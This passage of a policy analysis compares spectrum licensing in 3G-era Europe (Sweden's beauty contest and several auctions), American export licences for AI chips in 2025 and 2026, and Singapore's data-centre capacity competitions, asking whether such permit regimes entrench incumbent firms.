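Sweden's contest was much simpler than an American broadcasting hearing. In the first stage the regulator, PTS, checked each applicant's finances, technology, business plan and expertise. In the second it scored applicants only on how many people and how much land they promised to cover, and how soon, and they could work out their own scores. PTS invited applications in May 2000 and announced the winners on 16 December. The losers appealed, but a court upheld the decision in June 2001. So hearings need not take years if the criteria are few and measurable.

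Telia, the former monopoly, was still mostly state-owned and had 51 percent of Swedish mobile subscriptions, but it failed the first stage. According to Hultén, Andersson and Valiente's *3G Mobile Policy*, Telia proposed 4,100 base stations at a cost of 6.8 billion kronor, while HI3G, owned by Hutchison and the Swedish investment company Investor, promised 20,184 for 36.9 billion. PTS concluded that Telia would need three times as many stations in the countryside, and that its network there would be too slow for the video calls in its own business plan. The Irish Times called Telia the first former monopoly in Europe to lose in its own country (*`Surprise' as Telia misses out on award of licence*).

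The second stage hardly distinguished the five applicants that reached it. Europolitan, HI3G, Orange and Tele2 all promised to reach nearly everyone by the end of 2003, and each got the maximum score of 3,977 points. Telenordia promised to reach 98 percent, scored 3,940 and lost. If it had made the same promise as the others, PTS would have had five equal applicants for four licences. Hultén and colleagues observe that PTS did not treat the cost or speed of these plans as a problem, although Europolitan and HI3G each intended to build about 700 base stations a month.

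Bjuggren (2005) argues that this is the central weakness of a beauty contest, because promises are easy to make and hard to enforce. An auction winner pays before it starts. PTS tried to enforce its licences. Orange asked for three more years and for permission to cover 8.3 million people instead of 8.86 million (The Irish Times, *Orange seeks 3G delay in Sweden*). Vodafone, which by then controlled Europolitan, asked for two more years because it could not get building permits for masts. PTS refused both requests, and Orange left Sweden in December 2002. None of the remaining firms met the deadline. If a regulator awarded chip permits based on safety promises, strict enforcement might likewise drive out newcomers.

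Less than a month after losing the contest for a licence, Telia agreed with Tele2 in January 2001 to build a shared network on Tele2's licence. Losing did Telia little harm, because Tele2 needed a partner with masts and money. HI3G and Europolitan formed a second partnership, which Orange joined in May. The licences allowed this because each holder had to reach only 30 percent of its promised population with its own radio equipment. As a result, the four licences produced only two networks in much of the country. After Orange left, Telia and Tele2's joint company agreed to buy Orange's licence too, subject to official approval, according to RCR Wireless' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004).

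### What happened to the newcomers

Italy's auction and Spain's beauty contest also admitted newcomers, which makes it possible to follow eight of them.

| Newcomer | Award | Main backers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIW | Britain, auction | Hutchison | Opened in 2003 as 3, merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025 |
| Andala | Italy, auction | Hutchison | Opened in 2003 as 3, merged with the incumbent Wind in 2016 |
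| HI3G | Sweden, contest | Hutchison, Investor | Opened in 2003 as 3, still operating |
| MobilCom | Germany, auction | France Télécom | Returned its licence in 2003 without opening a 3G network |
| Orange | Sweden, contest | France Télécom | Left in 2002 without opening a network |
| Group 3G | Germany, auction | Telefónica, Sonera | Closed in 2002 and later lost its licence |
| Ipse | Italy, auction | Telefónica, Sonera | Never opened a network |
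| Xfera | Spain, contest | A group of investors | Opened in 2006 as Yoigo, now part of a larger operator |

Newcomers succeeded and failed under both hearings and auctions, and their owners explain the results much better than the method does. All three of Hutchison's companies built networks, while France Télécom's two and the two owned by Telefónica and Sonera failed. Sonera also gave up a licence it had won in Norway's beauty contest.

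Hutchison made about $15 billion in 1999 by selling its stake in the original British company Orange, so it could afford to lose money for years. Its European 3G business did not report a full year of operating profit until 2010. DoCoMo bought a fifth of Hutchison's British 3G company for £1.2 billion in 2000 and sold the stake back to Hutchison in 2004 for about a tenth of that. France Télécom had borrowed heavily to buy Orange and expand abroad, and in 2002 it was cutting back wherever it could.

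The British reservation worked in that it added a fifth network that lasted. Orange and T-Mobile merged in 2010, and the European Commission blocked Hutchison from buying O2 in 2016. Britain has had three networks since the Vodafone merger, but for 22 years customers had one more choice than they would otherwise have had. Germany's two extra licences added no lasting competitor. The country was back to four operators by 2004, fell to three in 2014 and gained a fourth, 1&1, in 2023. The Netherlands went from five operators to three by 2007. Tele2, which had bought Versatel, later won spectrum reserved for newcomers and built a Dutch network, but merged with T-Mobile in 2019. Sweden still has four operators. One of them, HI3G, bid in an auction of further frequencies in November 2025 but won nothing, according to PTS's *Beslut om tillstånd att använda radiosändare i 1800 MHz-bandet*.

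A licence alone did not create a competitor. The newcomers that lasted either had owners willing to lose billions or could share the cost of a network. AI developers need less money to start, because they can rent computing power and add to it gradually, but competing at the frontier now takes just as much.

### Did high fees drive firms out?

Two models suggest that they could. In the model in *Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Market for Mobile Telecommunications* (Gruber, 2002), a higher licence fee leaves room for fewer firms. Suppose that, before paying for its licence, each firm would earn 16 in a market of four firms, 11 in a market of five and 8 in a market of six. Six firms can make a profit if the fee is 5, but only four can if it is 12.

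That reasoning applies only before the firms pay, since a fee already spent does not change the decision to build. Fees can still affect building afterwards if firms borrow to pay them. *License Allocation and Performance in Telecommunications Markets* (2005) models firms that borrow for both the licence and the network when demand is uncertain. In the model, the more a firm borrows for its licence, the less it invests, so an auction, where firms pay more, leads to less building than a beauty contest.

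MobilCom and Group 3G, which each paid more than €8 billion, fit both models. But Orange paid Sweden an application fee of only 100,000 kronor, about $10,000, and left anyway. A high price can also deter firms when there is no auction. France held a beauty contest with a fixed fee of about €5 billion per licence, and European Sources Online reported that Telefónica, Suez Lyonnaise des Eaux and Bouygues Telecom withdrew. Only two firms applied for the four licences. France later cut the fee sharply, and Bouygues took the third licence. The fourth went to a newcomer, Free, almost a decade after the first two. Free opened its network in January 2012 with prices so low that the incumbents had to cut theirs.

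### The cross-country studies

Hazlett and Muñoz used quarterly data from 1999 to mid-2003 for 28 countries, 19 of which awarded licences by auction. They estimated two equations together. In the first, the price of a minute of calls depends on market concentration, the amount of spectrum and population density. In the second, the number of minutes people use depends on that price, income and the cost of fixed-line calls. Prices were higher in more concentrated markets and lower where operators had more spectrum.

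They then used the equations to simulate changes in policy. In a country like Britain in early 2000, an extra 140 megahertz, the amount in the 3G sale, would cut the price of a call from about 27 cents a minute to 23 and give consumers a gain worth about $39 billion. The British auction raised $34 billion, but this was a transfer from the firms, so society gained only the harm avoided by collecting less in taxes. At the usual estimate of 33 cents per dollar, that was about $11 billion. The consumer gain from putting the spectrum into use was therefore more than three times the gain to society from the auction revenue.

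Hazlett and Muñoz also disagree with Klemperer about Belgium and Greece. Each country offered four licences in 2001, set a minimum price and sold three, all to incumbents. Klemperer saw no obvious reason to criticise the minimum prices, since the two countries raised more than twice as much per inhabitant as Switzerland had. Hazlett and Muñoz calculate what consumers lost because the fourth licence went unused.

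| | Belgium | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' loss if a newcomer would have taken the licence free | $2.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Consumers' loss if the incumbents would have shared the spectrum | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Gain to society from all the auction revenue | $0.14 billion | $0.14 billion |

The figures depend on a model that assumes every country responds to spectrum alike, but the gap is wide enough that large errors would not close it. Withholding capacity to raise money was not worthwhile even if no newcomer would have entered. The same method gives a loss of $67 billion over seven years from the American C block, which small firms won and then left mostly idle. A set-aside can therefore do more harm than good if its winners cannot use the spectrum.

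Few 3G services opened before 2004, so the data mostly describe older networks and are of little use for judging the effect of the 3G awards. Two other studies examined that effect directly and reached different conclusions.

Park, Lee and Choi (2011), in *Does spectrum auctioning harm consumers?*, compared 21 OECD countries and found no evidence that auctions or high fees led to higher 3G prices, later launches or more concentrated markets. They acknowledge that their sample is small and their method simple. A null result from so few countries is weak evidence. In Hazlett and Muñoz's data, the price of a minute averaged 21 cents, with a standard deviation of 8 cents. If prices varied as much in a sample of 21 countries split evenly between the two methods, auctions would have to raise prices by nearly half before a simple comparison could reliably detect the effect. Controlling for income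 and other differences would help, but the comparison could still easily miss a 5 percent increase.

Kuroda and Baquero Forero (2017), in *The effects of spectrum allocation mechanisms on market outcomes*, compared seven outcomes in 47 countries that awarded spectrum between 2000 and 2008. They used two estimators that require fewer assumptions than an ordinary regression about how other differences between countries affect the outcomes. The share of people using 3G was between 1.04 and 8.95 percent lower in countries that held auctions. They conclude that auctions meant to raise revenue leave consumers as well as firms worse off. An earlier version, Baquero and Kuroda (2011), *Treatment effects analysis of the third generation mobile phones spectrum auction*, suggested that weaker competition might be the reason.

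The range runs from almost no effect to a substantial one, and a study that tests seven outcomes has a fair chance of finding a difference in one of them by accident. Countries also did not choose their methods at random. Japan and South Korea, where 3G caught on first, both held beauty contests, but they also had strong domestic manufacturers and customers who already used the internet on their phones. If the sample includes them, they could account for part of the result. Auctioned licences were also not always more expensive. According to ITU, South Korea's contest brought in almost $2.9 billion, more than the Dutch auction.

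GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, argues most strongly against high spectrum prices. Its *Effective Spectrum Pricing* (2018) links them to slower networks, lower take-up and more expensive data, and estimates that consumers lost $250 billion in countries where spectrum cost more than the global median. GSMA's members would benefit from cheaper licences, and the link may not be causal. If a government releases too little spectrum, auction prices will be high and service will be poor, and cheaper licences would not fix the service.

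*Impact of spectrum prices on consumers* summarises a 2014 study by Gary Madden and colleagues of 49 licence awards, which found that newcomers were more likely to enter when governments held auctions and when they offered more licences than there were incumbents. The finding on licence numbers matches the British and Dutch cases. The finding on auctions is compatible with the lower take-up that Kuroda and Baquero Forero found, since an auction could admit a newcomer that then built its network slowly or not at all.

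These samples cannot show which method is better, because the awards were not independent of one another. Bidders learnt from each sale who was strong and formed partnerships before the next. Firms also paid for licences in one country with money they might have spent on building networks in another. Some of the cost of the British and German auctions may therefore have fallen on countries that held beauty contests, and a comparison between the two groups would not capture that effect.

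## American export licences for AI chips, 2025 and 2026

The United States runs the largest permit regime for AI hardware. It requires licences to sell advanced chips to other countries but not to use them at home, so a company that trains its models on chips in Texas does not need an export licence for them. If the regime entrenches anyone, it does so by protecting American companies from foreign rivals, or some foreign companies from others.

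### How an export licence works

The seller, such as Nvidia, AMD or a distributor, applies for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. BIS passes the application to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Officials from the four departments try to settle any disagreement in committee. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, but this period pauses whenever BIS asks the applicant for more information.

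BIS publishes a review policy for each type of sale. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, they start with no preference and weigh the chip, the buyer and the risk of misuse. Neither policy fixes the number of licences, so buyers don't compete for them as broadcasters did, and BIS can approve every application or none.

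Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the nationality of the buyer. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 or H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The first controls on such chips date from October 2022. A year later BIS applied the presumption of denial to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to Macau, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies based in those places also needed a licence to receive chips anywhere else.

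### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many chips could go to the middle tier.

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | None |
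| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Singapore and 17 members of the European Union | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, not counting small orders and approved operators |
| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

A company could avoid the middle tier's limit by becoming a validated end user, the rules' term for an approved data-centre operator. BIS had created this status for data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS would grant it only after a "thorough" review, in which an operator might have to describe its customers and security, and that the host government would also have to give assurances.

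The Diffusion Rule split the status into universal and national versions. Universal status, for companies from the first tier, let the holder build data centres anywhere outside the third tier under one authorisation. The holder could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first tier, and had to stay below 7 percent in any single country there, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. American holders also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. National status covered named locations and was open to companies from the middle tier, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It allowed a company up to about 320,000 chips in a country over two years.

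Few frontier developers could have held universal status. The status was meant for operators that owned their computing capacity, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Holders also had to meet security standards close to those the federal government sets for cloud companies that store its most sensitive unclassified data. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already met the federal standards because they sold cloud services to the government. The likely holders were therefore the companies that already owned most of the world's AI compute. Some cloud and telephone companies in allied countries could also have qualified, but only after paying to meet the security standards.

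The percentage limits also favoured larger companies. A company with 2 million H100s could have put almost 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times the limit for all Malaysian buyers without approved status combined. A company with 20,000 could have put fewer than 1,400 there. But anyone outside the third tier could have bought 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which Morrison Foerster notes the White House put at roughly 1,700 chips. Universal status would therefore have added almost nothing in any one country for a company with fewer than about 24,000 chips.

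The research firm SemiAnalysis described the rule as regulatory capture by Microsoft. Oracle was building heavily in Malaysia and had the most to lose from the 7 percent limit among the large American cloud companies. One of its executives, Ken Glueck, argued that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. The Biden administration replied that the overwhelming majority of orders, including those from universities and hospitals, fell below the 1,700-chip threshold, and that companies from the middle tier could apply for national status.

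That answer deals with small buyers but not with the middle-sized cloud companies that might have grown into rivals. However, Microsoft asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the quantity limits on middle-tier countries. It would have had little reason to do so if it expected the rule to entrench it, unless it thought that losing customers in those countries would cost it more than it gained.

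In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out who was right. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rule therefore shows how a quantity limit on chips might favour large firms, but not by how much.

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 was then the company's best chip of the previous generation. BIS followed in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X just fits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well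 above the limit. The applicant has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
- the computing power of that chip model shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the chips are not for military use, and no company on the government's blacklists will get them or use them remotely;
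- the buyer screens its own customers and has described its physical security;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The conditions favour established chipmakers in two ways. First, a company can sell in China at most half as many chips of a given model as it has shipped in the United States, so Nvidia can export far more than AMD or a newcomer. Second, the rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, which grandfathers products instead of companies. A start-up that launches a slower chip than the H200 in 2027 would face a presumption of denial, while Nvidia could keep selling the H200.

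The testing condition also brings in tariff revenue, because the chips are made in Taiwan and must be imported to be tested in the United States. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the United States raised its tariff on chips of the same class to 25 percent at the same time, with exemptions for chips that stay in the country. If an H200 sells for $30,000, the Treasury collects $7,500. The government therefore receives part of the scarcity rent that the licence creates, as it would in an auction, although it sets the price instead of finding out what buyers would pay.

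BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the standard form would take half an hour to complete. That estimate leaves out most of the work, such as collecting lists of the buyer's remote users. The seller bears the cost of this work, which is small compared with the value of a large order. At $30,000 a chip, a licence for 75,000 chips covers more than $2 billion in sales. A chipmaker has much less reason to do the same work for a laboratory that wants 500 chips.

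### Who received licences, and whose chips arrived

American law normally keeps export licences confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish those for China. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved 879,868, or 26 percent. These totals do not show whether BIS refused the rest or had not yet decided. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest.

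| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 8.5% |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | – | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | – | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 4.9% |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | – | 0.5% |
| Other approvals | – | – | 35.0% |

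The shares in the table are calculated from the published numbers. Seven of the nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS limited what each buyer could get from each supplier. If so, the limit worked like a holding cap. DiDi got as many AMD chips as ByteDance, which spends far more on AI, and ByteDance could double its total only by buying from both suppliers. If no other buyer got more than ByteDance, the approvals score between about 820 and 1,400 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, depending on who received the rest, which is not highly concentrated by American merger standards.

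The list contains no specialist model developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. Some of these developers may be among the other approved buyers, and they can also rent computing power from Alibaba or Tencent. Zhipu, a leading developer, could not qualify because the Commerce Department put it on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies, in January 2025. The Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies had less effect. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on it, though some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences.

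Chinese buyers needed permission from their own government as well as an American licence. Beijing had discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips to help its own chipmakers, and in July 2026 the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) quotes analysts who thought the Chinese government then allowed limited imports to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity, while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

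The first chips reached China in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, and a few other technology companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

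Beijing's choice was much more concentrated than Washington's. Two equal buyers score 5,000 on the index, and both were already among the largest technology companies in China. But they received only about 2 percent as many chips as BIS had approved, far too few to entrench them.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that reached Chinese buyers. The American records list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped" and date from 11 May, three months before the first reported deliveries. EconoTimes cites a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding licences. Any estimate of how the licences affected Chinese developers rests on press reports of two deliveries.

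### The guidance of May 2026

Since November 2023, a company based in China or another embargoed country had needed a licence for advanced chips even if it wanted them for a data centre elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its new worldwide licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then announced it would not enforce. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

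For a year, some exporters had been unsure whether a company such as ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence. Leaving existing operators alone was a mild form of grandfathering, because a Chinese company that had built a data centre abroad early kept its chips, while one that started in June 2026 had to apply for a licence.

### The rule of November 2026

The guidance covered Chinese companies that bought chips but not those that rented them. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

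The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released on 16 November that took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule rather than BIS.

Under the first part, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s. They would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year at 40 percent of their top speed, roughly half of what GPT-4's training is thought to have needed in 2022. Data centres that work together as one count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. The rule also covers an operator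 that takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

The second part requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The secretary of commerce can add more countries. American officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing chips on, Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

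| Exemption | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Commercial recommendation systems, exempt from the remote-access licence | Online shops and social media companies, including Chinese ones |
| Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, exempt from the five-country licence if the required reports are filed | American cloud companies and developers of any size |

Stan describes the reports as monthly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the seller must file them, which would leave the American buyer with almost no compliance cost.

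The American exemption depends on nationality, whereas the Diffusion Rule's universal status depended on size and security. A small American company can build in Malaysia as freely as Amazon can. A Japanese or French cloud company, which would have been eligible for universal status, now needs a licence there, as does every Malaysian one. The exemption also covers companies with an American parent, so a data-centre operator in one of the five countries could avoid the licence requirement by selling itself to an American company. Such sales would bring the operators' chips under American ownership even if no licence application were refused.

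A third part of the rule affects companies that design chips. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is on a list of approved companies, most of them large and well established, or can show that the chip is not controlled. The November rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to show this. That puts a chip start-up in Singapore at a disadvantage against Nvidia and AMD, which are on the list.

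The rule is too new to have produced any evidence of its effects. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12-million threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres.

### Rivalry between countries

The controls have kept Chinese holdings of AI hardware small. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million. Chinese holdings would have roughly doubled if all the chips that BIS approved had arrived, but the 20,000 that arrived by August added about 2.5 percent.

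The controls have not necessarily entrenched the American developers. The best Chinese open model was about three months behind the leading closed ones in early December 2026, four years after the first controls. Chinese developers made up for some of the missing hardware by renting computing capacity abroad, using chips more efficiently and learning from the leaders' published work. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller or China might have overtaken the United States, and no data can show which. The November rule will be a better test than the earlier ones because it restricts the rented capacity that Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out.

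The effect on chipmakers is easier to see, and it is in the opposite direction. American licence refusals and Beijing's import permits both kept Nvidia out of the Chinese market, where Huawei has overtaken it as the main source of computing power. The two governments had opposite reasons, but together they protected Chinese chipmakers from the world's strongest competitor.

### Rivalry within countries

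The export rules have almost no direct effect on competition inside the United States, since developers there don't need a licence. The January conditions give American customers priority for the chips. That should slightly ease shortages for all of them, though the largest developers gain the most because they buy the most.

In China the rules probably help companies with large existing businesses. ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou all run recommendation systems, so they can keep renting chips abroad for those systems without a licence and use more of their chips at home to train models. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business, so they don't benefit from this exemption. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a rented chip is being used to rank videos or train a language model, which makes it somewhat easier for companies with recommendation systems to train models on rented chips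 without being detected.

One of the January conditions could hurt challengers more than established companies. If a Chinese cloud company rents out its licensed chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a start-up from publishing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s. Chinese start-ups have won users from much larger companies by publishing weights, so the condition would hurt them more than an established platform that trains models for its own products on its own chips. There are so few licensed chips in China that the condition can have affected hardly anyone yet.

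## Singapore's competition for data-centre capacity

Singapore rations the buildings and electricity for computing and leaves chip purchases to whoever wins the space. It paused approvals for new data centres in 2019. Since 2022 it has awarded small amounts of new capacity through two competitions, which work like comparative hearings without the courtroom procedure.

### The pause

A data centre's capacity is the electrical power it can draw, measured in megawatts (MW). MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to Parliament from the Ministry of Trade and Industry, says the government had approved 14 data centres with 768 MW on industrial state land in five years, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five. Because of this growth, the government stopped releasing state land for data centres and allowing new ones on state land that companies already held. It told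 the industry in 2019 and spent more than two years consulting on what should follow. In January 2022 the ministry said it would still welcome data centres but would be "more selective" (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022).

Companies could still build projects that were already approved, as DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial* notes, so capacity kept growing. The ministry counted about 1,000 MW in 2021, and MDDI (2026), the digital development ministry, reported more than 1,400 MW in February 2026. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the competitions can have supplied at most 60 MW of the increase, so most of it probably came from approvals that predate the pause. The pause therefore protected companies that already had permission to build, much as the American television freeze protected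 stations already on the air.

### The two calls for applications

The Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the first call for data-centre proposals from 20 July to 21 November 2022 and received more than 20. On 14 July 2023 they provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four winners (EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*), and later made the awards final. Analysts had expected no more than three winners and 60 MW (Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*).

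The agencies aimed to allocate more within 12 to 18 months, but the second call did not open until 1 December 2025, more than 28 months later. Companies had four days to register their interest and until 31 March 2026 to submit proposals, and the agencies again received more than 20. On 21 August 2026 the agencies provisionally awarded 50 MW each to four operators, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial island where the state is preparing a data-centre park for up to 700 MW. The agencies will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold a third call.

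EDB (2022) and EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) set out the criteria. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.25 means that cooling and everything else use a quarter as much energy as the computers.

| Criterion | First call, 2022 | Second call, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PUE at full load | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
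| Green building certificate | Platinum | Platinum, under a 2024 standard |
| Energy source | Plans for renewable energy and new fuels | At least half from listed sources, such as low-carbon hydrogen or biomethane |
| International role | How the project would strengthen Singapore as a hub | The same, plus AI and resilient infrastructure |
| Economic contribution | Total investment and spending, plus activities such as research | The same, plus training and help for companies based in Singapore |

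Neither set of criteria gave weights, and the agencies said they had judged the proposals "holistically", so applicants could not work out their own scores in advance, as they could in Sweden's 3G contest. The agencies still judged quickly, taking less than eight months from closing date to award in the first call and less than five in the second, whereas American broadcast hearings could last years. Construction takes much longer. Equinix, an American operator that won in 2023, expects to open its building at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, more than seven years after the pause began.

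### Who won

| Award | Winner | Capacity | Data centres in Singapore before the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Equinix (United States) | 20 MW | Five |
| 2023 | Microsoft (United States) | about 20 MW | Yes, for its cloud service |
| 2023 | AirTrunk (Australia) with ByteDance (China) | about 20 MW | Yes, AirTrunk |
| 2023 | GDS (China) | about 20 MW | None |
| 2026 | Equinix | 50 MW | Five, with a sixth under construction |
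| 2026 | Digital Realty (United States) | 50 MW | Three |
| 2026 | Keppel Data Centres (Singapore) | 50 MW | Several |
| 2026 | ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (Singapore) | 50 MW | Six |

The 2023 announcement gave only the total capacity. The Straits Times' *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment* (2024) put Equinix's share at 20 MW, so the other three also averaged 20 MW. The site counts for 2026 come from Koh's *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (2026).

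GDS was the only clear newcomer, so newcomers won about 20 of the 280 MW in the two calls, or 7 percent, and nothing in the second. GDS was new only to Singapore, since it was already China's largest data-centre operator. It has since split off its overseas business as DayOne, which is building the site. EDB's *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center* confirms that DayOne had no data centre in Singapore before. Unlike Britain's sale of 3G licences, neither call reserved capacity for newcomers.

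The 280 MW awarded, taken alone, has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,735, just under the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Equinix's quarter of the total accounts for more than a third of that figure. But the awards equal only a fifth of the capacity Singapore already had, so concentration in the whole market depends far more on who got approvals before 2019.

### What a smaller firm could have offered

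The efficiency standards were probably the easiest for a small firm to meet. Anyone building a new data centre can buy liquid cooling and efficient servers, and a large operator's older buildings don't help it meet the standards. Since all the winners promised the same certificate, the standards probably did more to screen out weak proposals than to choose among good ones.

The energy rule in the second call was harder to meet. If a winner's 50 MW refers to its computers, the building will draw 62.5 MW when full and need green sources for half of that, about 31 MW. Few suppliers sell low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia in such quantities, and those that do will probably prefer buyers that can sign long contracts. The Jurong Island park will probably let the winners share some of the equipment, but applicants needed a believable plan before they could get a place there.

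A firm with a single site had little to offer on international links. The agencies said the 2023 winners would help add submarine cable capacity, open exchanges where competing networks can connect, and link their Singapore sites with data centres abroad. GDS was new to the city but could offer such links because its Singapore site was part of a plan that also covered Johor in Malaysia and the Riau Islands in Indonesia.

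The economic criterion also favoured size, because the agencies asked for total investment rather than investment per megawatt. Equinix committed S$348 million to its 20 MW. At the same cost per megawatt, a 50 MW building would need about S$870 million, before any spending on research or training. A company with a very large project can also apply at any time through a separate scheme for projects with "transformative and outsized" benefits to Singapore.

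The criteria may not fully explain why established firms won. The announcements name only the winners, so nobody outside the agencies can tell how many small firms applied or how they scored. Some may not have applied because a proposal cost too much or because they missed the four-day registration period.

### What happened to the rest

Unsuccessful applicants could rent space from the winners or build elsewhere, and many companies built in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. The credit rating agency Fitch forecasts that much of the demand left over from the second call will go there too (BusinessToday, *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia*, 2026). Fitch counted 10 MW of data-centre capacity in Johor in 2021 and about 1,400 MW in 2024 (The Star, *Johor data centres operating capacity can reach up to 5,000MW in 2029*, 2025). The property firm Cushman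 & Wakefield, which counts more strictly, found 1,110 MW in operation and another 602 MW under construction in mid-2026 (Foo, *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*, 2026).

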